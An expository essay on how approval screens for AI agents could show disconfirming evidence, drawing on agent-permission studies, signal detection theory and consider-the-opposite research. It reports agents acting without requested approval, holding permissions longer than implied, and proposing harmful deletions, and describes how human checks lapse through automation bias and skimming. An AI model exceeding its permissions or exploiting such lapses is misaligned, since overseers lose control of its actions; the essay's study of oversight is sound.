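# Presenting disconfirming evidence to people who approve AI agents' actions

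## What an approval request asks of a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice a user can ignore, an agent can act on its own mistakes. In an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) identify this ability to act as what separates agents from earlier generative AI.

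Many agents stop before a consequential step and ask a person to allow or refuse it. The message is an approval request, and the person who answers it is the approver. Would approvers decide better if the request also gave them reasons to refuse? Psychologists have studied related questions for decades, and researchers have more recently begun to test approval screens. Any answer has to count both the harmful actions approvers allow and the good ones they refuse, because a screen that frightens people into refusing everything will stop every harmful action but make the agent useless. A new screen is an improvement only if approvers refuse more of the harmful actions without refusing too many of the good ones.

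### How an action comes to a stop

A present-day agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model can't delete a file by itself, but it can write a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, for example the command line and a command to run there. A separate program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that go through hundreds of these rounds.

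Approval happens after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. In Anthropic's developer kit for its Claude models, the harness first checks the call against standing rules, which allow or refuse some calls without anyone seeing them. If no rule decides the call, the harness passes the tool's name and inputs to code written by the application's developer and waits, indefinitely if necessary, for a response. The approver can allow the call, allow it with altered inputs, allow it along with all similar future calls, or refuse it and give a reason, which is sent back to the model.

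The kit lets the developer design the approval screen, so there is no technical barrier to showing more information on it. But for a deletion, the main input is a command containing a file path, and someone has to gather anything else the approver should know.

Products differ in when they ask for approval. Under the standard preset, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits files and runs commands inside its working folder without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network, and it always asks when a connected app labels a tool as destructive. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 used approval at run time. They write that a single coding job can set off dozens of approval prompts.

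Some products now send fewer approval requests to a person. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts in a mode where an automatic classifier decides most requests. Codex users can send theirs to a reviewing agent.

### What the person sees

When Claude Code needs approval, it shows a short screen. An example in Anthropic's documentation contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and a notice that the command requires approval. The person can approve the command, approve it and end further requests about it, switch to the automatic mode, or refuse.

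The agent probably writes the description. In *bash.rs*, third-party code on docs.rs for this kind of command tool, the description is one of the tool's inputs, with an instruction to keep it to five to ten words. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's own software. If Anthropic's software works the same way, the agent proposing the action also writes the sentence that a hurried approver relies on.

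Longer commands are harder to judge. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval request contained a chain of shell commands that tested whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the substitution and searched the file afterwards. The request didn't show the actual effect, which was one changed word in a two-line file. A short command can show even less of what it will do. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

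One practical reason to show commands is that the harness has the command before anything runs, while the effect exists only afterwards unless the software can do a trial run. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that comes close to this by holding back an agent's changes until a person has reviewed a list of modified and deleted files. Reviewing the list can't undo a password leak, so their design still asks for approval before the agent reads sensitive files.

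Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, and counted uninformative approval prompts as a contributing cause in 31. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically. People post when something has gone wrong, so neither number gives the rate at which prompts mislead. In those 80 cases nobody was reading requests, so better wording might have helped only indirectly, by giving people less reason to turn prompts off. Zhong and colleagues think that frequent, uninformative prompts are part of why people do so.

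Agents sometimes act without asking for approval, and an approval can last longer than the request implies. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, on its "Needs approval" setting, created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered and offered no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and accessed Gmail freely. When Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, asked to delete files in a folder, its request implied that the permission would lapse with a new task, but the old session still had the permission when reopened.

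### The storage folder

Neither the Claude Code prompt nor the Codex prompt contains a reason to refuse. An invented example helps show what such a reason might look like.

Someone at a small firm asks an agent to reduce the cloud storage bill. The agent finds a large folder whose newest file is fourteen months old, calls the folder unused, and asks to delete it. The storage service's access log, however, shows that the folder was read three days earlier. Deleting the folder would do real damage if a monthly report still uses its files, but would be fine if the read came from a virus scanner that opens everything. A designer could add any of five things to the agent's request.

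| Addition | What the screen might read |
|---|---|
| Generic warning | "Deleting files can cause data loss. Check before you approve." |
| Explanation of the action | "This folder has had no new files for 14 months. Deleting it saves $60 a month." |
| Confidence figure | "Confidence that this folder is unused: 90%." |
| Counterevidence | "The access log shows a read from this folder three days ago." |
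| Decision-relevant uncertainty | "Unknown: which program made that read. If it was the virus scanner, deletion is safe. If it was the billing program, invoices will fail." |

The warning is the same for every deletion, so it can't help anyone tell a bad deletion from a good one. At most, it makes people more reluctant to approve deletions in general. The explanation is accurate and specific to this folder, but it gives only reasons to approve, and an agent that had overlooked the log would write the same thing.

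If nine in ten folders with a 90% confidence figure really are unused, the figure gives the approver a fair idea of how worried to be, and they could sensibly refuse when no backup exists. But it doesn't show them where to look. Codex's automatic reviews can include a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action, so they fall somewhere between a warning and a confidence figure.

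The log entry gives the approver something to check. Disconfirming evidence, or counterevidence, is information that makes it less likely that the proposed action is correct, safe or wanted. The logged read is counterevidence because programs open live folders more often than abandoned ones. But if a scanner sweeps the whole store every week, a read three days ago is almost no evidence that the folder is live.

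An uncertainty is decision-relevant if resolving it could change whether the person approves or refuses. Many unknowns don't qualify. For example, the agent may not know who created the folder, but quite possibly no answer would affect the decision. A decision-relevant uncertainty also points to a next step, which here is to look up the account that made the read. A yes-or-no prompt makes that step easy to forget, but an approver in Claude Code can ask for it by refusing with a comment, which the agent receives as the reason for the refusal and works from.

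All five additions show the approver something. A designer could instead ask the approver to supply the objection, with a prompt such as "Give one reason why deleting this folder might be a mistake." In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend asking questions like this at high-stakes moments, including what evidence would change the person's mind.

An approval request can show the approver counterevidence or ask the approver to think of some, and these fail in different ways. Showing it works only if somebody has already found it and got it right. Asking for it takes the approver's time and draws only on what the approver happens to know. An approver who has never opened the access log won't work out that the folder was read three days ago, but may well know that the accountant pulls figures from it every quarter, which no software has on record.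 An experiment in which people had to think up objections is therefore at best weak evidence about a screen that displays them.

### Three biases in the reader

Even with the log entry on the screen, an approver might make poor use of it.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for, notice and believe information that fits what one already thinks. In the example, the word "unused" leads the approver to believe that nobody uses the folder. An approver who then opens the folder to check sees old dates, takes them as proof and stops checking, though those dates were the agent's only evidence.

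*Anchoring* is the pull that the first figure or answer exerts on later judgements. Mitchell and colleagues describe a form of it in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. Someone who starts from "delete" needs a reason to move away from it and may not move far enough, so they dismiss the read as "probably a scanner". If the same person had seen the log first, they might have started from "in use".

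*Automation bias* means accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An approver with this bias never opens the log, assuming the agent must have checked.

The mistaken approval looks the same in all three cases, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Showing the log entry on the screen could help an approver who would never have opened the log, but it may do little for one who has already explained the entry away. Bias isn't always the cause, either. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` without knowing what the script contains has no evidence to weigh.

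### The approver's load

Mitchell and colleagues' August 2026 position paper reports no experiment of its own, but draws on earlier automation research to explain why the approver's job is harder than a yes-or-no question suggests. The approver is usually also the user, who is trying to do their own work while checking the agent's. The material to check includes the model's reasoning, tool choices, tool inputs and plans, as well as the messages between its parts, and it accumulates faster than anyone can read it. For each request, the approver needs to judge the action with expert knowledge of the task, foresee side effects, and remember both the plan and what the agent has already done.

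For the storage folder, that means knowing how the firm's billing works, realising that the agent went by the date of the newest file, and recalling whether a backup exists, probably while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that relying on agents wears down the skills needed to check them. Some of the evidence they cite comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so this loss of skill is a concern for approvers but not yet well established.

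Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim, and 20.6% that they approve by default. About a third check which file the request names. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than 47.7%. Salerno and colleagues also quote a figure of 93% for the share of Claude Code's prompts that users approve.

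People do pay more attention to deletion requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69.2% said they are less likely to grant a deletion than other requests. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and prefers to delete it by hand even when the answer is good. This habit is sensible, but asking why produces an explanation of the action, and in the storage example that explanation was accurate but left out the log.

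Mistakes of this kind can also stay hidden for a while. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) presented scenarios of agent failure to 73 experienced users, who thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where the timing was known, but people can't report harm they never noticed, so any such collection will overrepresent harm that was noticed quickly. In the storage example, the deletion would succeed and the bill would fall, and the firm would discover the mistake when the next report failed to run.

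## How to tell whether counterevidence improves decisions

Suppose a firm gives its staff a new approval screen, and the share of harmful proposals they allow falls from 50% to 20%. The screen may have helped them recognise harmful proposals, or it may only have made them nervous about approving anything. An approver could bring the share down to zero by refusing every proposal without reading it.

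*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on approval screens for agents, reports two rates. The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that approvers allow, and the *legitimate approval rate* is the share of acceptable proposals they allow. Someone who refuses everything scores 0% on both.

Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates, because it can stay flat while they rise or fall together. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged AI outputs with and without help from a model. Across all eight datasets, the help changed the accuracy of three-person panels by two percentage points or less. On unsafe plans written for agents, however, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% when the model offered three candidate answers with reasons,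 and to 84.9% when it split the task into parts. On safe plans, accuracy rose. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused all of the change.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

When a screen shows counterevidence, approvers often allow fewer harmful proposals but also fewer good ones. The screen may have improved their judgement, or it may only have made them less willing to approve proposals. Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed as a way to study people who oversee AI.

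The theory assumes that every request arouses some amount of suspicion in the approver. Harmful requests arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some harmful requests look innocent and some good ones look odd. The approver refuses whenever suspicion passes a certain level. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the two groups. *Response bias*, written c, describes where the approver has set the level. Researchers can work out both from the shares of bad and good requests that approvers refuse:

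d′ = z(share of bad requests refused) − z(share of good requests refused)

c = −½ × [z(share of bad requests refused) + z(share of good requests refused)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. The same change in share moves z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For example, going from 98% to 99% raises z about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

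d′ measures how well an approver distinguishes bad requests from good ones. It is 0 when the approver refuses both at the same rate. A negative c means the approver generally leans toward refusing, and a positive c means they lean toward approving.

| Screen | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Old screen plus a red warning | 80% | 33% | 1.28 | −0.20 |
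| Old screen plus a relevant log entry | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The warning and the log entry both cut the approval rate for unsafe requests from 50% to 20%. But the warning doesn't change d′, so approvers refuse more requests without getting better at telling safe ones from unsafe ones. With the log entry, they refuse as many unsafe requests as they do with the warning, but no more safe ones than before.

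The formulas don't work for the approver who refuses everything, because z(100%) is infinite. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total number of requests. Someone who refuses all six bad requests and all six good ones then has a refusal rate of 6.5/7 for both, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.47.

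Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is free of response bias only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Researchers can't check this with yes-or-no answers, but they can with graded ones, for example on a scale from "certainly fine" to "certainly harmful", because they can then calculate both refusal rates at every possible cut-off.

Studies of misinformation training disagree about whether it helps people tell true news from fake or only makes them more suspicious. Several studies had tested *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games meant to teach players to spot fake news, by comparing average ratings of news items. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies and found that players had not become better at telling true from fake,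 but were calling more of everything false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos did improve discrimination, without making people more suspicious in general. The larger analysis is probably the better guide to whether such training works. Ratings of fake items alone could not have separated better discrimination from general suspicion, and the unsafe approval rate alone cannot separate them for an approval screen.

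### The point at which refusing pays

An inclination to refuse isn't a fault in itself. Someone who approves payments from a company account should refuse on less suspicion than someone who approves edits to a draft. How much less depends on how much harm comes from approving a bad action compared with refusing a good one.

Let H be the cost of approving a harmful request, B the cost of refusing a good one, and p the probability that the request on the screen is harmful. Approving then costs pH on average, and refusing costs (1 − p)B. Refusing is cheaper when

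pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(H + B).

If approving a harmful action is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the approver should refuse when the probability of harm is above 50%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/21, or 4.8%.

The rule comes from medicine, where a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out the classic version and warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. For an approver, H must be the full severity of the harm if it happens. It should not be reduced because the harm may never happen, since p already accounts for that. The rule also assumes that the approver must decide now, with no further checks available.

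### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose that 2% of deletion requests like the one for the storage folder are harmful, that H is 20 and that B is 1. An approver who knows nothing else should approve every request, because the 2% risk is below the 4.8% threshold. The average loss per request is then 0.02 × 20 = 0.40, compared with 0.98 if the approver refused every request.

Suppose the screen now shows whether anything has read the folder in the past week, and that 80% of harmful deletions and 10% of harmless ones involve a folder with such a read. Of 1,000 requests, 20 are harmful and 980 harmless. A recent read appears in 16 of the harmful requests and 98 of the harmless ones, so the probability of harm given a recent read is 16/114, or 14%. That is well over the threshold, so the approver should refuse, even though about six in seven of the refused deletions would have been harmless.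 Without a recent read, the probability of harm is 4/886, or about 0.5%, and the approver should approve.

Over the 1,000 requests, this approver makes 98 wrongful refusals, each counted as a loss of 1, and 4 harmful approvals, each counted as a loss of 20. The total loss is 178, or 0.178 per request, compared with 0.40 before. Showing the recent read therefore reduces the loss by 0.222 per request, which is worthwhile only if the effort of reading it, measured in the same units, is less than that.

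If B is a minute of lost work, the limit of 0.222 comes to only 13 seconds per request, including the 886 requests in 1,000 with no read to report. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took about 22 seconds longer with a full event log than with a bare prompt. A designer can loosen the limit by displaying the line only when there is a read. The approver then has to study it in 114 cases out of 1,000, and could spend nearly two minutes on each before the time spent outweighed the benefit.

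Many true facts that seem relevant don't meet this standard. Suppose that 80% of harmful deletions involve a large folder, but so do 60% of harmless ones. Size is evidence of harm, because large folders are more common among the harmful requests. But a large folder raises the probability of harm only from 2% to 2.6%, and a small one lowers it to 1.0%. Both are below the 4.8% threshold for refusing, so the approver should approve either way, the average loss stays at 0.40, and knowing the folder's size has no value for this decision. An approver who was alarmed by the size and refused to delete large folders would raise the average loss to 0.668, which is worse than if the screen had left size out.

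A designer can check a sign quickly by dividing how often it appears in harmful requests by how often it appears in harmless ones. This ratio is 8 for the recent read and 1.33 for the large folder. A sign justifies a refusal on its own only if its ratio exceeds the number of harmless requests per harmful one multiplied by B/H, which here is 49 × 1/20, or 2.45. The formula comes from signal detection theory, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Weak signs can still justify a refusal together, because the ratios of independent signs multiply. Four signs as weak as folder size, all pointing towards harm, would exceed 2.45, though three would not.

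### Which uncertainties are decision-relevant

The 0.222 that the recent read saves is its *value of information*, which is the expected cost of the best decision without the information minus the expected cost of the best decision with it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use this quantity as an upper bound. An ideal reasoner would gain the full amount, and a real approver who skims the line or misjudges the odds will gain less.

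Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that information has no decision value unless at least one possible finding would change which action is best. An unknown is therefore decision-relevant if at least one answer with a real chance of being true would move the probability of harm across the refusal threshold. It belongs on the screen if the expected benefit of resolving it also outweighs the time and effort of reading about it and finding the answer.

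In the storage example, the approver doesn't know which program read the folder. Once the approver has seen the recent read, the right choice is to refuse, with an average loss of 0.86 from blocking good deletions. Looking up the account behind the read is worth up to 0.86, because it would avoid that entire loss if it settled whether the deletion is harmful. For a folder with no recent read, an equally conclusive check would avoid a loss of at most 0.09, so the same effort is worth nearly ten times as much when there is already a sign of trouble.

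Whether an uncertainty matters to the decision also depends on the size of the losses from mistakes. If a harmful deletion caused a loss of 50 instead of 20, the threshold would be just under 2%. An approver without further information should then refuse every request, but one who knew the folder's size could safely approve deleting small folders. Knowing the size, which made no difference before, would reduce the average loss by 0.192 per request. Screen designers therefore need to know roughly how much a mistake would harm the user to decide which facts to show.

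Shah and colleagues found the same dependence in medical data. They combined an image classifier with five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, and estimated what each reading would add. When they treated both kinds of error as equally bad, the readings that improved the prediction most also tended to be the most valuable for the decision. When they treated a false alarm as five times as bad as a missed case, 97.4% of the readings had no estimated value for the decision among the tenth of cases where the radiologist disagreed most strongly with the classifier. The radiologists' readings were the same under both weightings. These results are estimates from a statistical model, and the study did not observe doctors changing their minds.

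### What a sound experiment needs

Counterevidence could help approvers by telling them something new or by drawing their attention to something they already had. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed entirely from facts the decision-maker already has can't help an ideal reasoner, so if it helps people, it does so by helping them use those facts. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs at least two screens with the same facts arranged differently. Hossain and colleagues built four screens. The first three add information step by step, from a short description of the action up to the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order. The fourth has the same facts as the complete log, but links the relevant events and states their combined effect. Any difference in decisions between the last two screens must come from the presentation.

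The experiment must include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and some of the harmless requests must carry counterevidence too. In the worked example, a recent read appears in 98 harmless requests and only 16 harmful ones. If only harmful requests carried counterevidence, participants could score perfectly by refusing whenever they saw any, and the experimenters would learn little about real use.

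Deciding which requests count as bad is difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experimenters can reduce the problem by giving participants an explicit instruction from the user, such as "send summary totals only", and counting a request as bad when it breaks the instruction.

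Participants also need to know how serious each kind of mistake is and roughly how common bad requests are. Otherwise a cautious participant may be choosing sensibly but assuming different consequences from those the experimenters had in mind. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't blame errors on bias unless participants had the information an ideal reasoner would need. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find bias, only 10 met this condition.

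Whether a warning improves decisions can depend on the base rate of harmful requests. With H at 20 and B at 1, the red warning in the earlier table cuts the average loss from 5.05 to 2.17 in an experiment where half the requests are harmful. When only 2% are harmful, the same refusal rates give an average loss of 0.40 with the warning and 0.30 without it, because the warning blocks many good requests for each harmful one it stops.

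Experimenters still have a practical reason to use half-and-half mixtures, as Hossain and colleagues did. Their 80 participants made 960 decisions, so at a base rate of 2%, only about 19 would have concerned harmful requests, and most participants would never have seen one. Researchers can recalculate the drawbacks of a screen for a lower base rate, as in the previous paragraph, but this assumes that people refuse at the same rates when harm is rare. They may not, since *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people missed more targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. A better design would give different groups different base rates and use many more requests.

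The results should include decision time, because a warning has to help enough to justify the time spent reading it. They should also include confidence, because an approver who doubts a wrong decision might ask a colleague, but one who is certain of it will not. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents, and their confidence stayed about the same from task to task although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Researchers can measure how well confidence matches results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, which is the ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones. If 2% of requests are harmful, an approver who reports a 2% risk for every request is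 perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them.

Finally, a trial has to last long enough for approvers to get tired of the screen. A first session can't measure habituation, the decline in attention to a signal that someone has seen many times. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study answered 12 requests in about 20 minutes. A trial lasting weeks would also show whether people switch the prompts off or tell the software to allow more actions without asking. Laboratory sessions usually prevent them from doing either.

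Such a trial would have to count harmful actions that never reached a person as well as those that someone approved. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) shows why. Participants who had written their own permission rules approved 66.8% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the ordinary approval condition. But their rules had already decided some actions automatically, so the two groups were answering different sets of requests, and the gap doesn't establish that writing rules made people careless.

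## Asking people to consider the opposite

Asking the approver for an objection is easier to implement than displaying counterevidence, because it needs no access log or extra software. Psychologists use the term *consider-the-opposite* for instructions to think of reasons why one's current judgement could be wrong. They have tested such instructions for almost fifty years, mostly on people answering quiz questions, estimating amounts or judging past events. These tasks don't involve allowing or refusing an action, so the studies don't report an unsafe approval rate or a legitimate approval rate. They do show how easily people find objections to their own judgements and how much those objections change the judgements.

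### Reasons against one's own answer

People are usually too sure of what they know. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reviewed quiz experiments in which answers that people called 90% likely to be right were right only about 75% of the time. Answers they called certain were wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people search their memories for evidence that supports the answer they favour and neglect evidence that contradicts it. If so, making people write down reasons against their answer should bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

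Seventy-three volunteers recruited through a student newspaper answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first set, they chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For the second set, they first wrote down reasons for and against each answer and rated the strength of every reason. They spent about three minutes on each question.

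In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer, wrote only one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. Some wrote the best reason for their choice, some the best reason against it, and some one of each. All had already answered thirty questions without writing reasons, which gave a baseline for each group. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers.

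| What participants wrote | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| One reason for it and one against | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 |

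Writing out every reason removed about two-thirds of the overconfidence. Writing a single reason against the chosen answer reduced it much less, from 7.4 to 5.2 points, a drop that could easily be chance. Koriat and colleagues based their conclusion on a calibration score instead. This score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers at each level of confidence, so zero is perfect. It improved from 0.015 to 0.009 for people who wrote a reason against their answer, a statistically significant change, and barely changed for people who wrote a reason in favour.

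Koriat and colleagues concluded that only the counter-reasons had helped. They had also expected improvement in the people who wrote one reason of each kind, and they tentatively suggested that even one supporting reason may be enough to bring the bias back. But that group may have improved after all. Its score fell from 0.012 to 0.006, as much as after a single counter-reason, though this time the fall wasn't significant. There is better evidence for their suggestion from 44 further participants, who wrote one reason for each possible answer before choosing and showed no improvement in calibration. Koriat and colleagues also noticed that when people wrote both kinds of reason, the objection often just qualified the supporting reason. A designer who puts "one reason for, one reason against" on an approval screen may well get the same weak objections.

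Of the 66 people told to write only a reason against their answer, 11 wrote entirely or mostly reasons in favour of it. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration was still significant when they were included.

An approver has to make a decision, not just state a probability, and neither exercise significantly increased the share of right answers. It rose by four percentage points when people wrote every reason and by one and a half when they wrote one objection. The clear improvement was in how much people trusted their answers. That is useful if a doubtful approver can check the access log or ask a colleague, but much less so if the only choices are yes and no.

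The doubt also appears to have been indiscriminate. Participants in the first experiment had rated the strength of each reason, and Koriat and colleagues compared those ratings with the participants' confidence. Confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. People who wrote down objections became less confident overall, but they were about as confident when they had rated the objection strong as when they had rated it weak. An approver who behaved like this would grow warier of every deletion after typing out objections, including deletions with only weak objections to them.

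### A request to be fair does less

The ordinary way to deal with bias is to tell people not to be biased. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this with telling them to consider the opposite, in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One experiment examined how people judge new evidence on the death penalty. People tend to find a study more convincing when it agrees with them, so the instruction was to ask oneself whether the same study would have seemed as good, or as bad, if its results had come out the other way. The other experiment examined how people test a guess about someone's personality.

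In both experiments, asking participants to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Lord and colleagues also tried a version without the explicit instruction, using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. This too reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. Among the early experiments, this version is the closest to a screen that displays counterevidence, because nobody told participants to look for objections.

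It is less certain how much bias there was to correct. An earlier experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper had become famous for finding that people who read mixed evidence end up with more extreme views. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that this happens infrequently, and that some apparent cases are people with no opinion forming a moderate one. If the effect is rare, an instruction that prevents it will change few judgements.

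Other attempts to correct bias by urging or warning people have also failed. Koriat and colleagues describe an experiment on *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an event was predictable once one knows that it happened. Urging people to work harder or warning them about the bias didn't reduce it, but having them write a short explanation of how the event could have turned out differently reduced it a great deal. This is a further reason to doubt that a generic warning on an approval screen, such as "Check before you approve", is effective.

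### What comes to mind

The usual explanation for why one instruction works where the other fails starts with how people test an idea. Someone who wonders whether the average German car costs 40,000 marks will think of a Mercedes or a BMW, because expensive cars fit the idea. When they then have to estimate the average price, those cars are still easy to recall, so the estimate comes out high. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, call this *selective accessibility*: considering a possibility makes the knowledge that fits it easier to recall, and people base their judgement on whatever they can recall easily.

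The same explanation can apply to confidence. *Known Unknowns* (2015) reports that much of the research on overconfidence attributes it to a tendency to look for evidence for a favoured hypothesis and to give that evidence too much weight. Its example is the belief before the Iraq war that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. The American government was promoting that hypothesis, and observers then found evidence for it. An agent that describes a folder as unused likewise gives the approver a hypothesis, though with less at stake.

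If this is right, trying harder won't help, because people will only recall more evidence of the same kind. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments in which neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning about anchors reduced anchoring. Asking people for evidence against their view should help, provided that they know some. They have already thought of the evidence for it, so asking for more of that should have no effect, as Koriat and colleagues found.

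The account also implies that any plausible alternative to the first idea should bring different knowledge to mind, so the objection needn't be the exact opposite. Hirt and Markman tested this in 1995 by having people explain more than one way an event might turn out. Explaining a second outcome made their judgements less biased, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, as long as it seemed plausible. For the storage folder, "these are last year's invoices, which the accountant still reads" could therefore help as much as a direct argument against deletion, but "a hacker is storing files here" probably wouldn't.

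### The price of a used car

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the instruction outside the laboratory. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent to the workplaces of 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked each of them whether it was worth repairing. He mentioned to half of them that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and to the other half that he thought it should sell for about 5,000. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for it and sell it for 4,500.

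Each mechanic or dealer first said whether the experimenter's figure was too high or too low. Half of them then heard that a friend of the experimenter had called the figure too high (if it was 5,000 marks) or too low (if it was 2,800), and gave reasons against it. Finally, they all estimated the price of the same car, which was in front of them. Those who gave no reasons estimated 3,563 marks on average after the high figure and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among those who gave reasons, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, which reduced the gap by two-thirds, to 347 marks.

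Only the people who gave reasons heard that a friend thought the figure was wrong, and in which direction, which is itself evidence. Mechanics might have lowered their estimates because of the friend's opinion rather than any argument they thought of. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that, among those who heard the high figure, people who thought of more arguments gave lower estimates, but the correlation was modest (−0.39, among about fifteen people) and could have been chance. It also isn't clear that the estimates became more accurate. Giving reasons moved them closer to the 3,300 marks that a dealer would pay, whether people had heard the high or the low figure, but after the high figure it moved them further from the dealer's selling price of 4,500.

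Mussweiler and colleagues ran a second study without the friend. They asked 31 students how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely Oskar Lafontaine was to be nominated as a candidate. Before each estimate, the students compared the probability with 20% or 80%, numbers they believed came from something like a wheel of fortune. Some then wrote three arguments that the event would happen, some wrote three arguments that it wouldn't, and the rest wrote none.

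Arguing for the event raised students' estimates and arguing against it lowered them, whichever number they had seen. Estimates were 0.51 standard deviations above the average answer after arguments in favour, 0.46 below it after arguments against, and almost exactly average with no arguments. The random numbers still affected the estimates, and the arguments didn't reliably reduce that effect. Both influences pointed downward for students who had seen 20% and then argued against the event, and these students gave the lowest estimates. With only ten or eleven students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate interaction between numbers and arguments.

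Arguments in favour also moved the students who had seen 80%, which fits badly with the idea that people have already thought of all the supporting reasons. The study also suggests that the instruction doesn't only correct judgements that are too high, because in this study arguing against a judgement lowered it whether or not it was too high to begin with. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that correcting for an influence that doesn't exist can make an accurate judgement inaccurate.

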